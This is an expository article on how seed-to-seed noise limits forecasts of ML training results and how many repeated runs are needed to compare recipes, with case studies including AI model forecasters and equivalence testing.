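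A forecaster can learn about a recipe's mean result from records of other experiments, but those records normally contain no information about the luck of a new run. Any error they remove therefore came from not knowing the mean. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a model of 100 million weights, 320 records raised the rank correlation of Claude Opus 5's forecasts from 0.62 to 0.90. If the results follow a bell curve, R² rose from about 0.41 to 0.82. The forecasts left 59% of the variance unexplained without the records and 18% with them, so noise can account for at most 18%. About 70% of that 59% therefore came from missing knowledge, unless the records shared seeds with the test runs and so revealed some of their luck.

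Giving the model records improved its predictions far more than additional reasoning did. Without records, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while the lowest setting with records reached 0.89. Reasoning can still help when the records mislead. For one proposed change, a variant of the Muon optimizer, a simple method that averages the results of similar changes predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, because such changes had usually helped in other settings. But this recipe already used Muon, and the change made the result 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a result 0.035 worse.

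Adding three related runs to the prompt also helped in tests by Zhao and colleagues, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Even with runs from the same series of experiments available, its average error on one group of pretraining runs was 0.108 nats. In a separate experiment with a 124-million-weight model, they measured a σ of 0.006 for the final loss, which would give an ideal forecaster an average error of about 0.005. The comparison is rough, because the recipes differ and the logged training loss fluctuates within a run, but noise between seeds seems to explain little of the 0.108-nat error.

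The 124-million-weight experiment also shows that some of the forecasters' errors came from missing information about a code change. The change stopped updating part of the network after step 150, later than anything the forecasters saw of the run. On average it raised the final loss by 0.116 nats, nearly 20 times σ, so noise could hardly ever reverse the order of a run with the change and one without it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly when they had a description of the change, but only 43% and 44% of them when they saw just the early curves and the settings.

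A forecaster could get all 36 pairs right by assuming that any described change does harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second set of runs in which one described change hurt and another helped. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 of the new pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 35. Both changes were large, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would rank small changes.

Changing the length of the final phase, in which the learning rate falls, had a much smaller effect. The longer phase lowered the loss by 0.011 nats on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an increase of about 0.09. Given only the curves and settings, it was right on 24% of these pairs. Noise pulls a forecaster's expected accuracy towards 50%, so accuracy this far below 50% suggests a wrong belief about the recipe. Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure while training a model to propose new experiments. Their predictor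 worked from a fixed set of records, and as the proposals changed, it eventually ranked them worse than random guessing would. Adding results from new runs largely prevented this.

In other settings, noise may account for more of the forecast error. Wang and colleagues predicted the results of training a small model on another model's answers, and their average error with records was 0.91 points. The score came from 60 contest problems with 32 attempts at each. Random sampling of the answers alone could give such a score a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, and even an ideal forecaster would then have an average error of 0.9. The actual sampling noise is probably lower, because some problems are much easier than others, but differences between training seeds add further noise.

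The surest way to separate error caused by run-to-run variance from error caused by the forecaster's ignorance is to repeat some of the experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn do to estimate the error of their ideal forecaster. Most of the other tests have no such estimate. Evidence from those tests suggests that ignorance is the main cause of error in predicting pretraining loss, but the main cause is still unclear for small benchmarks and reinforcement learning.

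### What the forecaster has already seen

The limits so far assume that the forecaster knows nothing about the luck of a run. If some observation has a correlation of r with that luck, and both follow a bell curve, the noise floor falls to

σ√(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 lowers the floor by only 13%. Halving it takes a correlation of 0.87.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster has to predict how much better a new run will score than a reference run. If neither run has finished, the luck of both is unknown and the floor is σ√2. If the forecaster knows the reference run's score, that run's luck no longer adds error and the floor falls to σ. A forecaster who also knows the recipes' means should expect a smaller gain if the reference run scored above its recipe's mean.

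A run's own loss curve can reveal much more, as Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights on computer-generated images and on records of chess games. Each model trained for roughly the length that makes the best use of its computing budget, and they used five seeds to estimate the average loss curves. They then rescaled each loss curve:

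ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

Here x is the share of training completed, L(x) is the loss at that point, and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited training. The rescaled curves of all the model sizes almost exactly overlapped. When the learning rate decreased to zero by the end of training, the curves differed from one another less than a single model's original losses differed between seeds, for up to the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. With a constant learning rate, the differences were about as large as those between seeds.

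Curves can agree this closely because the rescaling removes the effect of luck that lasts until the end of a run. Suppose one run's loss is 0.600 above L₀ after 80% of training and 0.500 above it at the end. In an unluckier run, both gaps are 2% larger, at 0.612 and 0.510. Dividing the first gap by the final one gives 1.2 for both runs.

Supercollapse rescales each curve using the run's own final loss, so it doesn't forecast that loss in advance. The rescaling also forces all the curves to meet at the end. But a forecaster could apply the result in reverse. If small models show that ℓ(0.8) is 1.2, and a larger run is at 0.612 after 80% of training, the forecaster would predict a final value of 0.612/1.2, or 0.510. The error could be smaller than σ because the observed value already includes most of the run's random variation, but the forecast has to wait until 80% of the run is done. The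 method also needs a good estimate of L₀ and a training recipe that suits every model size. When Qiu and colleagues increased the training data too quickly as their chess models grew, the curves no longer matched.

Another way to learn about a run's luck is to look at a different run with the same seed. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the ratio of the learning rate to the size of the weights:

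effective learning rate = η / ‖W‖

where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the overall size of a weight matrix. A step of a given length changes a small matrix proportionally more than a large one. Liu and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight model four times with very different learning rates. In each run they adjusted the size of the weights at every step so that the effective learning rate stayed the same as in the first run. All four runs had the same initialization and data order.

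After the opening phase, the losses of the other three runs differed from the first by an average of 0.0018, 0.0025 and 0.0026 nats. By the same measure, changing only the initialization gave a difference of 0.0111, and changing only the data order gave 0.0162. The matched runs agreed four to nine times more closely than runs with a different initialization or data order. These are averages over training, so they are not directly comparable with σ for the final loss. If the losses come from the training batches, part of the data-order difference may come from comparing losses on different text.

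The agreement is surprising because training amplifies tiny differences, and these runs differed far more than a rounding error would cause. Apparently much of the random variation in this model's loss comes from the initialization and data order, and persists even when training takes a different path. This is consistent with *The FID Lottery*, which found that hardware noise has a small effect. If so, a forecaster who has seen one run could predict the loss of an equivalent recipe with the same seed to within a few thousandths of a nat, well below the usual variation between seeds.

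The recipes have to be nearly equivalent. When Liu and colleagues removed one of the steps that rescale signals inside the network, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When they also froze the adjustable factors in the remaining rescaling steps, the difference reached 0.0184, which is more than the difference between seeds.

Their result also helps predict the means. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for loss curves to one set of training methods, then applied it to another method that keeps the size of the weights fixed. The formula remained accurate with the effective learning rate, but its error was 12.9 times as large with the ordinary learning rate. In this case, using the effective learning rate improved the forecast more than knowing the seed could have.

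### Whether only the run reveals a seed's effect

In deterministic training, a seed's effect on the result is fixed before the run begins, but there is no obvious way to find it with much less computation than the run itself. The usual arguments that no such method can exist are incomplete.

One argument is that training amplifies small errors. But this rules out only approximate simulations, and some chaotic processes have exact shortcuts. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Tiny differences in the starting value grow until the results are unrelated. Yet if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is exactly

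sin²(2ⁿθ)

and nobody has to compute the steps in between. The shortcut needs a very precise starting value, with about one more binary digit of θ for every step. A training program has its starting values exactly, so lack of precision would not by itself prevent a shortcut.

Another argument is that each step of training depends on the one before. That is also true of fitting a straight line by gradient descent. There, each step multiplies the distance to the best weights by the same matrix, I − ηH, so t steps multiply it by

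(I − ηH)ᵗ

A computer can replace 143,000 steps with 24 matrix multiplications by squaring the matrix repeatedly. This method doesn't work for a neural network because the curvature H changes as the weights change. No known method replaces it, and no known proof shows that a replacement is impossible for ordinary training recipes. Such a proof would have to show that every program for finding the result needs nearly as much work as training. A proof for a few specially built networks would not settle the question for the networks that labs train.

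Zhao and colleagues call the difficulty of predicting which runs will fail the "neural halting problem". They offer the name as a loose analogy with Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. The proof does not apply to a training run, which has a fixed number of steps and always stops. The evidence in their study concerns predictions made from a metric's curve. With 2% of the training budget left before a failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 61–67% of the time with 10% left. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gradients, outputs and saved checkpoints may give better warning.

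Any shortcut whose result correlates with a run's luck lowers the floor, even if it doesn't reproduce the run exactly. Dodge and colleagues found initializations that did well on several fine-tuning tasks, so results on a task that needs little compute could help predict results on one that needs more. But in the 300-million-weight pretraining experiment, roughly 63% of the variance seemed to come from particular combinations of initialization and data order. A forecaster who had learned the separate effects of both from other runs would still have a floor of √0.63 × σ, or about 0.79σ, though that estimate rests on only five runs per group.

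Researchers could test for shortcuts by training one recipe many times, fitting a predictor of the final result to the random choices, and checking it on new seeds. A predictor with a correlation of 0.3 would be a notable discovery but would lower the floor on forecast error by only 5%. The random choices may offer little predictive information for Jordan's fully trained image classifiers. Their errors are nearly independent from one image to the next, so predicting the score would require predicting many small, unrelated effects. Recipes with clustered outcomes are more promising because only one event needs to be predicted, such as which grammatical rule a run will learn.

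## When training runs have to be repeated

Anyone comparing two recipes needs enough runs of each to tell a real difference from luck. The number depends on how large the difference is compared with σ, the standard deviation across seeds. A large improvement may need only one run per recipe, while a small one may need more runs than any lab would pay for.

### How many runs a comparison takes

If a lab runs each of two recipes n times, the difference between their average results has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual convention, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the recipes are equally good.

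The lab also wants a good chance of detecting a real difference δ. For an 80% chance, δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per recipe:

n = 15.7 (σ/δ)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. The table applies the formula to the σ values that Madaan and colleagues measured in 7-billion-weight models.

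| Benchmark | σ (points) | Runs per recipe to detect 0.5 points | Runs per recipe to detect 2 points | Smallest significant gap between two single runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 11 | 1 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 41 | 3 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 1.11 | 78 | 5 | 3.1 |

The last column is 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. A researcher with one run of each recipe should treat any smaller gap as possibly due to chance. This threshold reduces false positives but misses many real gains. If the true improvement is exactly 2.77σ, the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time.

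The formula assumes that the lab already knows σ. If the lab has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs a stricter test, which typically requires about one more run per recipe. On HellaSwag, a lab with three runs of each recipe would then detect a half-point gain only about 60% of the time, and it would need four runs of each to reach 80%.

Ginjala and colleagues calculated how many seeds are needed to compare two speech-recognition systems by the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. For their model, detecting a difference of 0.5 in this ratio would take three seeds per system for gender, five for ethnicity and 94 for accent. They consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude because they estimated σ from six runs, and they interpret the 94 as "more than anyone will train". When they fine-tuned on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460, the requirement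 for ethnicity fell from five seeds to one, so a σ measured for one recipe can be badly wrong for a closely related one.

### Showing that two recipes are equally good

Researchers often report that a new method performs "on par" with an old one because they found no significant difference. But a small experiment would probably miss a real difference. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts a stricter procedure from drug testing to training runs. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The two methods count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin.

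This amounts to two tests, one against each end of the margin, and both have to succeed. If the methods really are equal, an 80% chance of showing it takes roughly

n = 17.1 (σ/margin)²

runs per method, slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of the same size. The formula is too optimistic if the methods differ at all, because the true difference uses up part of the margin.

Knopov had earlier compared two ways of training an image classifier that should also recognize unfamiliar images. The score was the probability that the model rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, and the methods would count as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.01. With two runs of each method, the average scores were 0.7022 and 0.7079. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, almost four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to +0.01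 that counts as equivalent. Knopov and Shvai estimate that an experiment of this size had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. Reaching an 80% chance would take 12 runs of each method if they were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0057. In their simulations, the formula was unreliable for very small experiments, so they recommend at least five runs per method even when it gives a smaller number.

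The second case study uses the MultiBERTs, 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT. On a test of 872 film-review sentences, differences between seeds alone make five runs per method necessary. Including the sampling error from the choice of test sentences would raise this to 20, but that error should be left out when both methods are tested on the same sentences and the claim concerns only that test.

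### Estimating σ from a few runs

The standard deviation of a small sample is usually too low. With three runs, it averages 0.886 of the true σ. Ginjala and colleagues correct for this by dividing their standard deviation by 0.952, the corresponding average for six runs. The run-count formula doesn't strictly need this correction, because it uses σ² and the sample variance is right on average. Using a corrected standard deviation from six runs in the formula raises the run count by about 10%.

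Imprecision is a much bigger problem. The number of runs needed depends on σ², so if σ is estimated from three seeds, the true requirement could be anywhere from about a quarter of the calculated number to 40 times it. Ten runs narrow the interval for σ to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

Researchers often run a pilot, a small first experiment that estimates σ, to decide how many runs the main experiment needs. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, all trained with the same recipe, so the true difference between any two groups was zero. They drew two groups of five runs as a pilot, calculated how many runs would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence, and then drew that many fresh runs for each group. The main experiments showed equivalence only 60% of the time with a margin of 0.01 and 66% of the time with a wider margin.

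About two-thirds of the pilots had given too low an estimate of the number of runs needed. A variance estimated from a few runs is too low more often than too high. This recipe also occasionally produced a model much worse than the rest, and ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Replacing the estimated variance with a cautious upper bound raised the success rate to 78–80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs.

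Pooling takes less compute when a team has already run many recipes a few times each. Half the squared difference in loss between two runs of the same recipe is a very rough estimate of the variance, and the average over many pairs is much more precise. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained 16 versions of a language model with about 51 million active weights twice each, and one of them three more times. The pooled σ was 0.0036 nats. If the losses are normally distributed and every version is equally noisy, the 95% interval for σ is about 0.0027 to 0.0053 nats.

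Before the repeats, Sengupta estimated the noise with a method that assumes most of the tested changes have no effect. The estimate was about 0.020 nats, nearly six times too high, because many of the changes did have an effect. A team that used this figure to plan its next experiment would have done about 30 times as many runs as it needed.

### Pairing runs by seed

In a paired comparison, the lab runs both recipes with the same seeds and averages the differences. If a seed affects both recipes in the same way, its effect cancels. Let ρ be the correlation between the two recipes' scores across seeds. Pairing multiplies the number of runs by 1 − ρ:

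n = 15.7 (1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model learns better after a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets. The researchers repeated one comparison of 3-billion-weight models using three seeds, and scored the models by their average over ten benchmarks.

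| Seed | Without warm-up | Gain from warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | +1.9 |
| 2 | 54.0 | +1.9 |
| 3 | 54.5 | +1.7 |

The gains have a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. It would have been about 0.31 if the scores with and without the warm-up had varied independently. Pairing therefore reduced the variance to roughly a seventh, although that ratio is unreliable because it comes from only three rounded differences. The gain was large enough that pairing didn't change the conclusion. A paired analysis gives 1.8 ± 0.3 points and an unpaired one gives 1.8 ± 0.5.

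In the same runs, pairing did not reduce the noise enough to confirm a small gain on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The warm-up changed the score by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. Pairing again removed most of the noise, because the scores with and without the warm-up rose together from seed to seed. But the average gain was only 0.2 points and the differences still had a standard deviation of 0.6, so confirming a gain that small would take more than 50 pairs.

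Using the same seed for both recipes does not always help. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, one between optimizers and one between activation functions, Knopov and Shvai found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, so a seed that was good for one recipe tended to be bad for the other. If those correlations held, a paired experiment would need 36 runs in total for the first comparison and 28 for the second, compared with 28 and 20 for an unpaired one. With only ten pairs, though, neither correlation was clearly different from zero, and pairing may have had no real effect.

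A shared seed is most likely to help when both recipes use the random numbers in the same way, which they did not when Thomas added biases to a model. Giving initialization and data order separate seeds and checking that both runs see the same batches avoids most of this problem.

### Repeating only the last stage of training

Teams usually repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining but doesn't capture the variation between pretraining runs. Knopov and Shvai separated the two sources of variance by fine-tuning each of the 25 MultiBERTs five times. The pretraining seed accounted for 38% of the variance on two of the three tasks and 13% on the third.

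With a share of 38%, the average of n fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model has a variance of

σ² (0.38 + 0.62/n)

The standard deviation of this average never falls below 0.62σ, however many runs the team adds. This limit doesn't matter to a company deciding how to fine-tune the one model it has, but a paper that recommends a fine-tuning method for pretrained models in general needs results from several such models.

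### Less noise in each measurement

Better measurement lowers the σ in the formula. A score from one checkpoint includes short-lived fluctuations, and averaging scores over several checkpoints of the same run reduces them. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the two approaches in 12 combinations of model size and training data. For the ten-benchmark average, the gain from the warm-up at the final checkpoint differed from the average gain over six checkpoints by 0.5 points on average, and the two gains always had the same sign. On BLiMP they differed by 1.5 points, and in half of the combinations only one of them showed a benefit from the warm-up. In one case, a gain of 2.9 points at the final checkpoint became a loss of 0.3 points when averaged over the six checkpoints.

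*Signal and Noise*, from the research institute Ai2, recommends the same kind of averaging. It also suggests leaving out the parts of a benchmark whose scores are mostly noise. Some developers merge checkpoints instead, averaging the weights of the last few into a single model. Both kinds of averaging reduce only the fluctuations within a run. If a seed makes a model lastingly better or worse, all of that run's late checkpoints share the effect, and only new runs can average it out. Averaging over a long stretch of training also slightly changes what is being measured, because the recipes may rank differently at early checkpoints than they do in the finished models.

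### Using each run in several comparisons

Sengupta tested five changes by training 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that each change was present in half of them. To measure the effect of one change, he compared the average loss of the eight combinations that had it with that of the eight that did not. Every run therefore contributed to all five comparisons. If he had compared each change separately with a common baseline, only the baseline runs would have done so.

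With two seeds per combination (32 runs), each comparison had a standard error of 0.0013 nats. Getting the same precision by testing one change at a time would take 16 runs of the baseline and 16 of each variant, 96 in total.

Replacing most of the ordinary feed-forward layers with sets of small specialized networks, called experts, had the largest effect. It lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, or 27σ, so one run with the experts and one without would have been enough to detect it. Extra normalization lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, or about 5σ. A gate on the attention layers had the smallest effect, raising the average loss by 0.0018 nats, or half of σ. Confirming an effect of that size by comparing just two recipes would take about 63 runs of each.

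This design measures a change's average effect across combinations, which may differ from its effect on the baseline. In a single run, the gate lowered the baseline's loss by 0.019 nats when it was the only change. The design also can't separate some effects from others. For example, the gate's measured effect includes any effect that appears only when the other four changes are made together.

Experiments at different model sizes can also serve as partial repeats. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn raw web pages into clean training text. They then pretrained models of three sizes on eight versions of the same pages, including the raw text. The version cleaned by their model had the highest average score at every size, 0.7 to 1.2 points above the runner-up on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. If all eight versions were equally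 good, a version chosen in advance would win at all three sizes with a probability of 1 in 512. This is good evidence that the versions differ, but weaker evidence that theirs is better than any one rival, because a version that was only as good as its best rival would still beat it at all three sizes one time in eight. All three sizes also used the same cleaned text, so any luck in preparing it affected all three results.

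### The winner's luck

Choosing the highest-scoring of many recipes creates a bias that a single comparison doesn't have. If 100 recipes are equally good and a lab runs each once, the highest score will on average be 2.5σ above the mean. On HumanEval, with a σ of 1.11 points, the winner would seem 2.8 points better than average although it is no better. The expected gap above the mean is 1.5σ for ten recipes and 3.2σ for a thousand.

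When the recipes' true means differ, the top recipe's lead comes partly from a real difference and partly from run-to-run noise. If both parts are normally distributed, the real share of the lead is on average s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the standard deviation of the recipes' true means and σ is the standard deviation across runs of the same recipe. This is also the highest R² a forecast can reach.

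Suppose s is 0.5 points. On HumanEval, the best of 100 recipes would appear to be 3.1 points above average but really be about 0.5 above. On HellaSwag, where σ is much smaller, it would appear to be 1.4 points above average and really be 1.2. Picking the winner is still better than picking at random, but its score is a bad estimate of how good it is.

Running the winning recipe again with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its average performance, provided the lab leaves out the run that won. Instead of repeating every recipe, the lab can run all 100 once and then run the best ten another five times each. That takes 150 runs, compared with 500 for five runs of every recipe.

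Significance tests have to allow for the number of comparisons. If a lab tests 100 useless changes at the 5% level, about five will look significant, and about half of those will look like improvements. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, the lab needs a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the 15.7 in the run-count formula to about 37.

This bias is a particular danger for automated researchers, because they can try so many changes. Suppose a system changes a recipe, runs it once, and keeps the change if the score beats its record. After 100 changes that do nothing, the record will be about 2.5σ above the recipe's true mean, and the system will have reported progress that did not happen. It will also reject more real improvements. A single run with a change that improves the mean by σ would beat the old recipe's mean score 84% of the time,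 but it would beat the inflated record only 7% of the time. Comparing every change with a fixed reference run avoids the rising record, but the changes that score best will still, on average, have scored above their true means.

### What a forecast is worth in runs

Noise makes single runs less informative as well as harder to predict. A lab that wants to know a recipe's mean result can run it n times, which gives a typical error of σ/√n, or use a forecast with a typical error of e. The two are equally accurate when

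n = σ²/e²

On HumanEval, a forecast of the mean score with a typical error of 1.11 points is as accurate as one training run, and a forecast with a typical error of 0.55 points is as accurate as the average of four. If the lab used the less accurate forecast to choose among 100 recipes, and the forecast's errors were independent across recipes, it would choose about as well as if it had run each recipe once.

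Pretraining loss is very different, because σ is so small that one run gives a far better estimate of the mean than a forecast does. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts had an average error of 0.108 nats, and Zhao and colleagues separately measured a σ of 0.006, so a forecast provides roughly as much information about the mean as 0.003 runs.

Choosing between recipes depends on the difference between their means, which a forecaster may get right even while misjudging both means. A forecast of the difference with a typical error of e is as accurate as an estimate from 2σ²/e² runs of each recipe. In practice, either the forecast or the runs can be more accurate. For the longer final phase that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol ordered 24% of the pairs correctly from the early curves and settings, while comparing a single run of each recipe would give the right order about 90% of the time.

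For a half-point gain on HumanEval, by contrast, the better recipe scores higher only 62% of the time when each recipe is run once. A forecaster who picked the better recipe 70% of the time would do as well as three runs of each. Confirming the forecaster's accuracy would take many runs, but a lab would only have to do that once and could then use the forecasts many times.

A lab can also combine a forecast with its runs. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives

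estimate = (n × average of runs/σ² + forecast/e²) / (n/σ² + 1/e²)

If the forecast is worth one run, adding it to a single run reduces the typical error by 29%, the same improvement as a second run. This assumes that the forecast's errors are independent of the luck in the runs and average to zero. Unlike the luck in repeated runs, a forecaster's mistaken belief does not average out when the same forecaster is asked again. The lab also has to know e, and a value measured on familiar recipes may be too low for an unusual one.

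### Compute and waiting time

Repeats don't depend on one another, so a lab with enough hardware can run them all at once. One 3-billion-weight run by Yamaguchi and colleagues took 2 days and 23 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 1,136 GPU-hours. Running two recipes with five seeds each would take about 11,360 GPU-hours, which is about three days on 160 GPUs or a month on 16.

If AI researchers think much faster than experiments run, repeating runs need not add much to the time they spend waiting, as long as they have spare hardware to do the repeats in parallel. The main drawback is that repeats use hardware that could have run other experiments. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one of their comparisons for this reason, since their 3-billion-weight runs alone had already used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

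A lab can use less compute, but more time, by running the repeats in batches and stopping once the answer is clear. It then needs a stricter threshold, because testing at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. This hardly matters for very large effects, such as a gap of 27σ after one run of each recipe.

### Questions that need repeated runs

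A forecaster can't estimate σ from a single run. They might guess it from similar recipes, but the guess can be far off even when only the task changes. For MultiBERTs fine-tuned in the same way, Knopov and Shvai report a σ of 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on the film reviews and 6.1 on RTE. Someone who used the MNLI figure to plan an RTE experiment would run about one-thousandth of the repeats it needs.

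Rare failures take even more runs to find. If a recipe fails on a share p of its seeds, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a lab needs 29 runs if one seed in ten fails, 59 if one in 20 fails and 299 if one in 100 fails. Knopov and Shvai warn that such failures can undermine a test of equivalence. With five runs per method, both groups will often contain no failures, so two methods can pass as equivalent even though one of them sometimes fails completely. Knopov and Shvai therefore estimate the failure rate separately from the mean.

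Training runs also have to be repeated when a recipe's results form two clusters, such as models that learn the right grammatical rule and models that learn a shortcut. If the chance of learning the right rule is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 runs. Showing that a new recipe raises that chance from 50% to 70% takes about 90 runs of each recipe. Adding test questions wouldn't reduce these numbers much, because each run still counts as only one success or failure.

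Labs can afford to repeat the training of a small model, or a short fine-tuning stage, this many times, but not a frontier pretraining run. Small models give only indirect evidence about large ones, because the chance of learning a rule can change with size. At the largest scale, the failure rate and the probability of each cluster will usually remain uncertain even after the lab has trained its model.
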